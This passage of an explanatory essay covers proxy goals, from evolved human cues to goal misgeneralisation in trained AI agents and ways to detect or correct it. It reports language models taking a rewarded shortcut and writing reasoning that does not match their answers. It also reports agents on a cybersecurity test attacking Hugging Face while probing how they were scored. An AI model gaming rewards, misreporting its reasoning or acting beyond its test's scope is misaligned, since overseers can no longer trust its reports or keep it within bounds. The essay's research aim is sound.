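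A person's sense of fullness may therefore rely on cues such as chewing and bulk, which used to accompany calories. People may also keep eating until they have had enough protein, which would lead them to eat more when protein makes up less of their food. Consistent with this, Hall's participants ate the same amount of protein on both diets, and the ultra-processed meals contained a slightly smaller share of it. Hall and colleagues estimated that this effect could account for at most half of the extra calories.

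Any of these could be an evolved rule misfiring, but the trials compared diets, so they can't show whether a rule is inherited or learned. That requires other evidence, such as newborn babies' preference for sweet liquids, which appears before they have had any chance to learn it. The trials also measured calories and weight over a few weeks, not fitness.

### Contraception

The sex drive evolved because sex led to births, but contraception lets people have sex without having children. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two, though people have continued to want sex. Samuelson and Swinkels give a 2% chance of a birth per encounter. At that rate, a couple would need around 100 encounters to have two children, while a couple who have sex once a week for twenty years have more than 1,000.

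People take the contraceptive pill because they know that sex leads to pregnancy. They use that knowledge to get the proxy, sex, without the outcome that selection favoured it for. A false belief therefore can't explain their behaviour, though it might explain an animal's.

Contraceptives are only part of the reason that births have fallen. French birth rates began to decline in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill, because couples wanted fewer children and found ways to avoid having them. But better access to contraceptives also lowers births. In 1977 health workers began to bring contraceptives to women's homes in about half of the 141 villages in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz later found that women in these villages had roughly 15% fewer children than women in the other villages. The programme later added health care for mothers and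 infants, which may explain some of the difference.

In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether people with small families have fewer descendants in the long run. They used records of some 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants up to 2009. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but they did not have enough children to make up the difference, so people with small families ended up with fewer descendants. The study is observational and covers one rich country, but it counts against the idea that modern couples limit family size in a way that maximises fitness.

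Whether contraception is a trap depends on the standard used to judge it. By fitness, it resembles the asphalt that traps mayflies, because people respond to the old cue and leave fewer descendants than they could. By well-being, the standard Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues recommend for people, a couple who wanted two children and had two have made a good choice.

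## Learned proxy goals in trained AI agents

Researchers who train an AI agent choose its training history, whereas biologists who find an animal following a misleading cue have to reconstruct the history behind the rule it follows. The researchers can make two goals earn the same reward throughout training, then separate the goals and see which one the agent pursues.

### The coin and the keys

Langosco and colleagues used simple video games for what they describe as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran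 to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often it would miss an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin less often, which means they had not learned to ignore it completely.

Other agents were trained with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomising the coin's place in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it more. The mouse agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed around 10%, so no single share is safe in every case.

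Running right and going to the wall had also earned the same reward in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. However, two parts of the agent seemed to have learned different proxies from the same rewards. The actor, which chooses the moves, kept running right. The critic, which estimates the reward still to come and guides the actor's training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them.

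In the keys-and-chests game, an agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by grabbing every key and opening chests along the way. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

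The wall in CoinRun had only been near the reward, whereas keys had helped the agent earn reward. The agent kept collecting keys after it had enough of them.

### Shields, trees and a bad guide

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues looked for the same failure in other kinds of system. One of their agents collected apples in a grid while monsters chased it. It gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision. It could also pick up single-use shields, each of which destroyed one monster. The agent trained in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step games, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so it did not put shields above everything else, but it took more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long games.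 Training on 100-step games removed the difference.

Another agent caused its own distribution shift. It earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once they had all gone, the agent cut them all down and had no chance to learn this.

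This kind of failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for two unknown values and then works out a sum. The model handled sums with one or three unknowns. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked, "What's 6?" In every example the computer had asked a question before answering, and the model did the same.

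These three cases were constructed deliberately, but a fourth turned up in an agent that other researchers had built to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that one too. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could see its own reward falling. When they instead turned its view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map.

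The examples show that the failure can happen in quite different systems. Shah and colleagues point out that the examples give little evidence of how often it happens, because the researchers designed many of them to fail.

### What an agent keeps from its training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, systematically varied agents' training history to test whether they could predict what an agent would pursue. The agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object, which could be a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. They earned one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other step.

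Twelve agents each trained on one object. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects, bringing the total to 108 agents. Each test maze contained two objects. The test added a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced every pair in 100 mazes.

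The agents could have wandered about or chosen erratically, since their training had never rewarded a choice between two goals. To check, Brown and Young borrowed the rating system used in chess. Each object gets a score V for each agent, and the agent picks object A over object B with probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that is 200 points ahead should win 76% of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's comparisons correctly predicted its favourite in the rest 89.73% of the time. That figure excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including another 190 that trained on their own or similar goals with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

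Shape usually counted for more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds, so the strength of each feature mattered too. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour counted for more in the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, so neither result is a general law about networks.

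Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, and the same pattern held across the agents trained in two stages. Agents trained on more colours and shapes also pursued more kinds of object afterwards.

If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red even more, but it valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change what the agent ended up pursuing. Order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

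### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, which is also the total number of colours and shapes. These numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If a maze contains only one object, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

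The model simulates training by adjusting the hidden numbers, a little at a time, in the direction that makes the agent reach its goal more often. A second term in the objective favours some randomness, so the goal's value stops rising at 1/τ, where τ sets the strength of that term. If training continues until then, it changes the value of any other object or feature by:

change = [1/τ − v(goal)] × similarity(other, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

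The similarities come from a table of numbers for pairs of features, which Brown and Young fitted once for all the agents. The term in brackets works rather like the prediction error in Q-learning. If the goal already has a high value when a stage begins, there is little left to learn and nothing else changes much.

The fitted τ of 0.698 makes 1/τ about 1.433. For simplicity, we can assume that every value starts at zero and each stage runs until the goal's value stops rising. For an agent that trains only on a red cross, the value of "cross" then becomes 1.433 × 8.468 / 12.570 = 0.97. An agent that has first trained on a red diamond already gives the red cross a value of 0.60, because it is red, so that value has only 0.83 left to rise to reach 1.433.

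| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 |

Both agents value the red cross at 1.43 and would appear to perform equally well in training. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the first would tend to go for the cross and the second for the ring. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". For example, a rat that has learned that a tone predicts a shock learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

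The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and it predicted the favourite correctly in 87.71% of comparisons, again excluding near-ties. The figure falls to 79.03% when Brown and Young exclude games in which an agent reached neither object and recalculate each object's share, presumably because the comparisons then include more pairs with only a weak preference. The researchers calculated both percentages on agents they had also used to fit the model. But the model's error hardly grew when they held out a quarter of the training histories. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents about twice as well as random guessing, by the researchers' main measure of error.

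A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, with 77.28%. One that used both stages but not their order got 87.10%, so order explains little of the overall variation, despite its large effect on some agents. These results come from one kind of network in tiny mazes, with a single training run for each history. The method transfers better than the results, since anyone able to train enough copies of a larger agent could ask the same question about it.

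### Language models that learned to answer "A"

Developers of language models also train in stages and often reward only the final answer. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, adapted the coin experiment to such models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the right option and using the required format. The right answer was always option A in one version of the training, while its position varied in the other. The questions and answers were otherwise identical, and both versions rewarded an answer only when it was correct.

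Researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,266 multiple-choice questions, then tested them on 135 new ones with the options shuffled. After ordinary training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got about 67% right and chose A a third of the time. After training in which A was always right, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although always choosing A would have earned them the same reward in training.

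Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. When asked for the difference in price between two boxes of juice, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A.

Mishra and colleagues counted these cases in two ways. In a strict check, they looked for the correct number at the end of the model's reasoning. They also had another language model judge whether the reasoning supported the right answer. The table gives the share of all test questions where the reasoning was right but the choice was wrong.

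| Model | Strict check: varied position | Strict check: always A | Judge: varied position | Judge: always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two methods give very different results for Qwen2.5-3B. The judge also found many such cases in some small models that had trained normally, so the judge's figures may be too high. Both methods still show a large rise in the models that learned the shortcut. A low score alone would have suggested that these models had lost their ability to do mathematics.

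The habit of choosing option A spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and similar topics, the share of A answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 27% to 77%. In another test, the same model had to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The model had learned to favour the first option, but a researcher who had not swapped the options could easily have concluded that it favoured killing.

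Another two hundred training steps with varied answer positions corrected some models. Others looked better on mathematics but still favoured A elsewhere, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the killing option in 70% of attempts when it was listed first. These numbers are rough because they come from one prompt and a short quiz, but they agree with Brown and Young's finding that what an agent learns early can survive later training.

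### A failure built in on purpose

In the experiments so far, training did not determine how the agent would behave in other conditions. Training can also make behaviour in those conditions worse. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of ordinary multiple-choice science questions. They then wrote sample answers in two styles. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Each answer begins with the name, so anyone can see which style the model is using. After learning from 1,500 samples, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, under either label. In symbols, it roughly followed a mixture of two policies:

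π(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + w₂ π₂(y | x)

Here x is the question with its label, y is the answer, π₁ and π₂ are the Alice and Bob policies, and the weights w₁ and w₂ start near one half.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A but fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions under label B. The model now nearly always answered as Alice, who refuses questions with label B. Training under label B instead had the opposite effect.

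Barzdukas and colleagues prove that we should expect this if training changes only each policy's weight in the mixture. A policy gains weight when it earns more than the mixture's average reward, so the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. These changes don't depend on what a policy would do under the other label.

The same pattern appeared with three other models, including one of 27 billion parameters, and with a mixture of twenty policies. In another version, questions carried a year and each policy refused questions dated after a certain point. Training on questions marked 2025 improved answers for 2025, and training on questions marked 2026 improved answers for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept retraining on the latest data would see improvement each time, but the model would still fail on the following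 year's questions.

The failure happened because the researchers had taught the model both policies beforehand. They present it as proof that such a failure can happen, but the result does not show how often ordinary training leaves such policies in a model.

### When behaviour justifies the word "goal"

Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing some task well, whether or not the system wants anything or represents the goal internally. To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill, they also require that the system could do the intended task in the new conditions, perhaps after a little tuning or with a better prompt.

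An agent can have several goals by this definition, because several descriptions may fit what it does. A description becomes more convincing when it correctly predicts something new. For example, "run right" predicted that the CoinRun agent would pass through the wall, while "go to the wall" did not.

Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent is pursuing a goal by comparing how probable its path is for an agent with a goal and for an arbitrary policy. They tested the method on paths they had generated by known rules in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that went straight to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. Both results were correct, but the method requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and the researchers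 say the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger worlds.

"Always choose A" barely qualifies as a goal. Shah and colleagues looked for cases where a system does well at a nontrivial task, and choosing the first option takes no skill. A heuristic with a single cue explains everything Mishra and colleagues observed. There is a stronger case that Brown and Young's agents have a goal, since they found their way to a preferred object through mazes they had never seen. If an agent takes another route to the same place when the first is blocked, an observer could predict this from its goal but not from a list of its past moves.

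Whether a model has learned a habit or a goal affects how it will behave in new conditions. A model with a habit of answering A will do so whether or not it helps, while a skilled agent pursuing a goal may find ways to reach it that never occurred in training.

### Inside a maze-solving network

Researchers have also looked at what a network computes, because behaviour can't reveal everything. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right region. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

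The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. When they replaced these numbers with ones from a different maze, the mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and differently if it wasn't.

The researchers could also steer the mouse by editing the network. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an online post about the same work, describes attracting the mouse to a nearby square by changing one number out of tens of thousands, although this worked less reliably away from the top right of the maze. The paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, reports the results of such edits for every open square in a set of mazes. On a normalised measure of how likely the mouse was to take the path to the chosen square, editing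 one channel averaged 0.647 and editing all eleven averaged 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

These edits show that the channels help determine where the agent goes, but not whether they hold something like a belief about where the cheese is or something like a desire for it. A network could record the cheese's position without having any desire for it, and false information can redirect an agent just as a new desire can.

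Other edits separated the mouse's attraction to the cheese from its attraction to the top right corner. Turner measured the difference in the network's internal activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it from the network's activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then ignored the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner drew the mouse there, and combining the two edits worked to a substantial but limited extent. The student project *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked at the network's convolutional layers, which process the maze as an image. It found that many channels in the last of these layers amounted to directions such as "go up" or "go right". When the cheese was outside its usual region, these channels often gave directions to the corner instead of the cheese.

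Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The mouse is drawn to at least two things, the cheese and the corner, and the layout of the maze affects which one it heads for.

Neither attraction has to involve planning. Planning is easier to see in networks that play Sokoban, like the one Bush and colleagues studied. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the learned connections that extend such a network's routes from the boxes and the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can form. Researchers can locate where the target enters this network's calculation, which is much better evidence that it represents a goal than skilful play alone.

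### Commercial models

Outsiders usually don't know exactly what a commercial model's training rewarded, which makes its goals harder to identify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed tips. They suggest that it was trained mostly on innocent questions, where an informative answer was always a good one, so it learned to be informative whatever the question.

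But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the tips. If so, the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the ratings. Researchers call that specification gaming and use "goal misgeneralisation" for failures that occur despite correct feedback. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation.

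A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026 and judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

That sounds like a proxy goal, with the score standing in for the skill the test was meant to measure, but METR's finding alone does not establish that the agents had learned one. An agent trying only to do its assigned task might also investigate the scoring to find out what counted as success. If earlier training had rewarded high scores however the agents got them, the attack would be closer to specification gaming. The agents might also have had no lasting goal of getting high scores, and have picked up the aim during the test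 from their instructions or from one another. Because they were exchanging messages, the hundreds of agents that behaved the same way are not independent observations.

The reasons agents write down are useful evidence, but they may not match how the agents choose. Mishra and colleagues' models wrote out one answer and chose another. A better test would compare agents with different training histories in situations where understanding the scoring could not help with the task. If some agents still investigated the scoring across many kinds of task, and neglected the work to do so, a learned proxy goal would become the more likely explanation.

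## When to set a rule aside and calculate

A nurse gives most patients the usual dose of a painkiller. To stop before giving a harmful dose, she needs a sign that a patient is unusual, such as a very low weight on the chart. She has to know the dose's purpose to judge whether a different dose would be better. She also needs an alternative, such as working out a new dose or calling a doctor.

An agent can lack any of these. The grebes in Poland recognised no sign in April that their chicks would go hungry in June. The CoinRun agents had the coin on the screen but had not learned that reaching it was the goal. Someone who knows what a third slice of cake will do has both the sign and the knowledge, but may still eat it.

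### Giving control to the less uncertain system

In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, the brain gives control to its cached learner or its planner, whichever is less uncertain. An agent built on the same principle would abandon an old rule in time only if its cached learner became more uncertain when conditions changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal has pressed a lever for food 100 times. The meals' values averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the animal's cached estimate of the average has a standard error (its likely distance from the truth) of 1/√100 = 0.1. Then the food goes bad. The animal eats four bad meals away from the lever, and its planning system calculates that pressing is now worth −1. This new estimate is based on only four meals, so its standard error is 1/√4 = 0.5. The cached estimate looks five times as certain, so the animal relies on it and keeps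 pressing.

Averaging the two estimates hardly helps. Statisticians usually weight each estimate by one over the square of its standard error, which gives the cached estimate a weight of 100 and the planner's a weight of 4:

(100 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 104 = 0.92

The standard error of 0.1 describes how precisely the animal knows what pressing used to be worth, but leaves out the chance that the value has changed. If the animal allowed for that chance by raising the cached standard error to 1, the planner would take control, and the weighted average would be −0.6.

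One repair is to make the cached estimate less certain with age. If the animal added 0.01 a day to the square of the cached standard error, the planner would become the more certain system after 25 days. But food can go bad overnight, and this animal would also doubt good habits after every long break.

An agent could instead judge each system by how well it has predicted recent events. Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty reported in 2014 that activity in parts of the human prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both systems in roughly this sense. This method suits changes that soon lead to events the agent didn't predict. The animal at the lever isn't surprised until it presses and eats, and an agent whose reward is a proxy may never be surprised.

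Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray proposed in 2011 that the brain plans only when the likely improvement in its choice is worth the delay. This rule still has the same weakness, because an agent that is sure of its cached values expects almost no improvement from planning and so doesn't plan.

### Asking an expert

An agent that can't rely on its own planner may be able to ask someone who knows better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule for this from earlier research. The agent should ask when:

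its own expected loss > the expert's expected loss + the cost of asking

Suppose a mistake loses 50 units, asking an expert loses 3, the agent errs 10% of the time, and the expert errs 2% of the time. The agent expects to lose 5 units by acting alone and 1 + 3 = 4 by asking, so it should ask. If it wrongly believes that it errs only 4% of the time, it expects to lose only 2 by acting alone, so it doesn't ask.

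*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested letting an agent ask for help in CoinRun. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right, then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. It asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, and a second agent that had trained on levels with randomly placed coins then chose the move. The researchers tried five measures of the first agent's uncertainty, such as the probability it gave to its most probable move.

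The agent reached the coin more often with any of the five measures than without help, even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Running right had always worked in training, so the agent was confident while making its mistake, much like the animal at the lever.

The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in training. It did better than the five confidence measures, especially when it used the agent's internal state instead of the screen, but no better than asking the expert at random moments. Random asking also clearly beat the confidence measures at the same frequency, probably because some of the questions came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

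To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies for deciding when to ask, this time on the test levels. Developers could not normally do this, because they don't have the new conditions in advance. Both policies far outperformed the other methods. The policy given the screen as input asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal state asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges.

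The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one. Still, a method that reads an agent's internal state can't detect a change that the state barely reflects.

Several of the same researchers then penalised agents for asking for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. For each step the expert controlled, the agent lost a share α of the expert's average reward per step. With α = 1, an agent that left the whole task to the expert would earn about nothing. The researchers scored each method over a range of α values.

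The agent never met the expert in training, so it had no direct way to learn when asking would help. Danesh and colleagues therefore trained a deliberately weak agent to stand in for the novice and used the fully trained agent as the expert. Methods tuned with these stand-ins came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

No single method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate set in rehearsal, was among the strongest. Confidence measures did significantly better than the anomaly detector in 10 environments. According to Danesh and colleagues, the main weakness was that most methods used a single threshold for asking, which is too simple for many tasks. Their experts were programs, and each question carried a fixed penalty. Human experts get tired, and in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) got better results from a system that tracked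 an expert's recent successes and failures to decide whether to defer.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that missed alarms may allow dangerous actions, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the system. The timing of an alarm also matters, because help is most useful before the agent has done something it can't undo.

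### Questions from language models

An agent can also ask a question and stay in control. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task, so that most of the gaps became apparent only once the model had started work. A simulated colleague supplied a missing fact if the model asked about it.

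Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts. When they had to ask for missing facts, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39% and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4%. The models often filled a gap with a plausible assumption and carried on.

The researchers also wanted to discourage models from asking about everything, so they scored questions by the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that were relevant) and recall (the share of gaps that the questions resolved). A model that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps would have 8% precision and 80% recall, but would score only 14.5%. Training a smaller model to raise this score improved its questions and its success at the tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming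 and databases.

These results show that a model can be highly skilled at a task and still poor at noticing what it doesn't know. They don't show how the models would respond to a distribution shift, because the tasks lacked information but were otherwise familiar.

### What a mentor can guarantee

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why an agent may need a mentor. The agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, it can't calculate which door to choose, and it can't learn by trying one because there is no way back.

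An agent with a mentor can provably learn to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent mostly acts on what it has learned but asks for help in states unlike any it has seen. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learned in one state remains a good guide in similar ones. It also requires standard limits on how complicated the learning problem can be.

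The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If *n* numbers describe each state, the bound on total regret over T steps grows roughly as:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving the bound takes 2^4 = 16 times as many steps with one number and 2^22, or about four million, times as many with ten. This is a worst case, and an agent in a more orderly world could learn much faster.

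*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that without the limits on complexity, even a mentor who can always avoid catastrophe may not be enough. In the worst case, the agent either needs excessive supervision or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Proxies undermine the assumption about similarity most. The hiker who relied on the lit window would think the hut was unchanged and see no reason to ask.

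### Training on the cases with the highest regret

Developers can also try to find the distinguishing cases before the agent meets them in use. Ordinary training aims for a high average score, so an agent can afford to fail in rare cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead study training that minimises the worst regret the agent could have in any maze:

π* = argmin over policies π of [max over mazes of regret(π, maze)]

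In practice, this becomes a contest between the agent and a second program that looks for training mazes where the agent has high regret. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the program chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score in any later mix of mazes is within ε of the best possible score.

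A policy's average regret over any mix of mazes is at most its regret in the worst single maze. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze.

A mouse that always runs to the corner would have a regret of 1 in a maze where doing so never reaches the cheese, so it would fail even a loose test of worst-case regret. A mouse that goes to the cheese in only half of the distinguishing mazes would also fail that test, although it could pass a strict test of its average score.

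A program that selected mazes for the mouse's lowest score could select ones with no route to the cheese. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the mouse would learn nothing from them and its regret would be zero. A program that selected for the highest regret would therefore leave them out.

The theorem holds only if the later mazes belong to the range the program can choose from and training comes close to the lowest worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train the agent in mazes that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and can reward it correctly there. Correct rewards are hard to ensure outside a game. If human raters approve of flattery in some unusual conversations, a program that measures regret by their ratings may choose those conversations for more training.

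The researchers tested the approach in three small grid worlds: the corner maze, a version of keys and chests, and a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. Two methods chose training levels by regret. One stored high-regret levels and replayed them, while the more advanced one, ACCEL, also made small random edits to them.

Ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and keys worlds, but only about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at even lower shares. When the researchers calculated the best possible score in each level exactly, ACCEL worked in all three worlds at every share above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

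Every method except ACCEL with exact scores still failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, because a program can't replay a kind of level it has never come across. If training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL worked only when its edits could create them.

Another failure came from estimating regret. Usually nobody knows the best possible score in a level, so the researchers also tried using the agent's own best score there instead. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but always opens just one. Its true regret is two chests, but its estimated regret is zero, so the program ignores the level. In the keys world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

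*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that a bad estimate can also direct training towards levels where the agent fails only by chance. A developer could train a separate agent to find the best score in each level, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computing when a task needs long training.

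### Inferring what a person meant

A robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush might learn to pack paintbrushes, even though the person wanted it to pack art supplies. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) use a language model to work out the broader aim, so the person doesn't have to state it. The model compares the person's demonstrations with other ways of acting in the same scene and describes the difference, for example as "pack art supplies".

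When the robot later encounters a new object, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that aim. The robot treats a relevant object as it would the matching object from training, and an irrelevant one as a distraction. The learned reward stays the same, so the robot needs no retraining.

A program that matched objects by appearance picked a dish scrubber as the closest match for a paintbrush, one that compared their names picked a toothbrush, and GIFT picked modelling clay. Simulations of four tasks with more than 50 new objects tested how often each method correctly predicted which of two sequences of actions the person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% in the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% in the two easier ones. It also ranked the new objects sensibly in two tasks with a real robot arm.

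Comparison with the next best method fairly shows what the inferred aim adds only where that method also used a language model. That version matched new objects to old ones without using the aim, and it often missed objects that belonged.

The robot in these tests received descriptions of the objects instead of having to recognise them, and a formula generated the person's preferences in the simulations. Amin and colleagues also say that the language model may describe an aim too broadly or too narrowly, and that the robot can't yet hold back when the aim is uncertain. For example, someone who packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook might want art supplies or everything on the desk. The demonstrations are consistent with both aims, just as the training mazes were consistent with both reaching the cheese and reaching the corner.

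Even an aim the person wrote down would be incomplete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models any objective given to an agent as a proxy for its designer's preferences, because those preferences are too complex to specify exactly. The robot's new proxy covers more situations than "pack paintbrushes", but someone who wanted art supplies for a child might not want the craft knife.

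### Hare's two levels and the charge of rule worship

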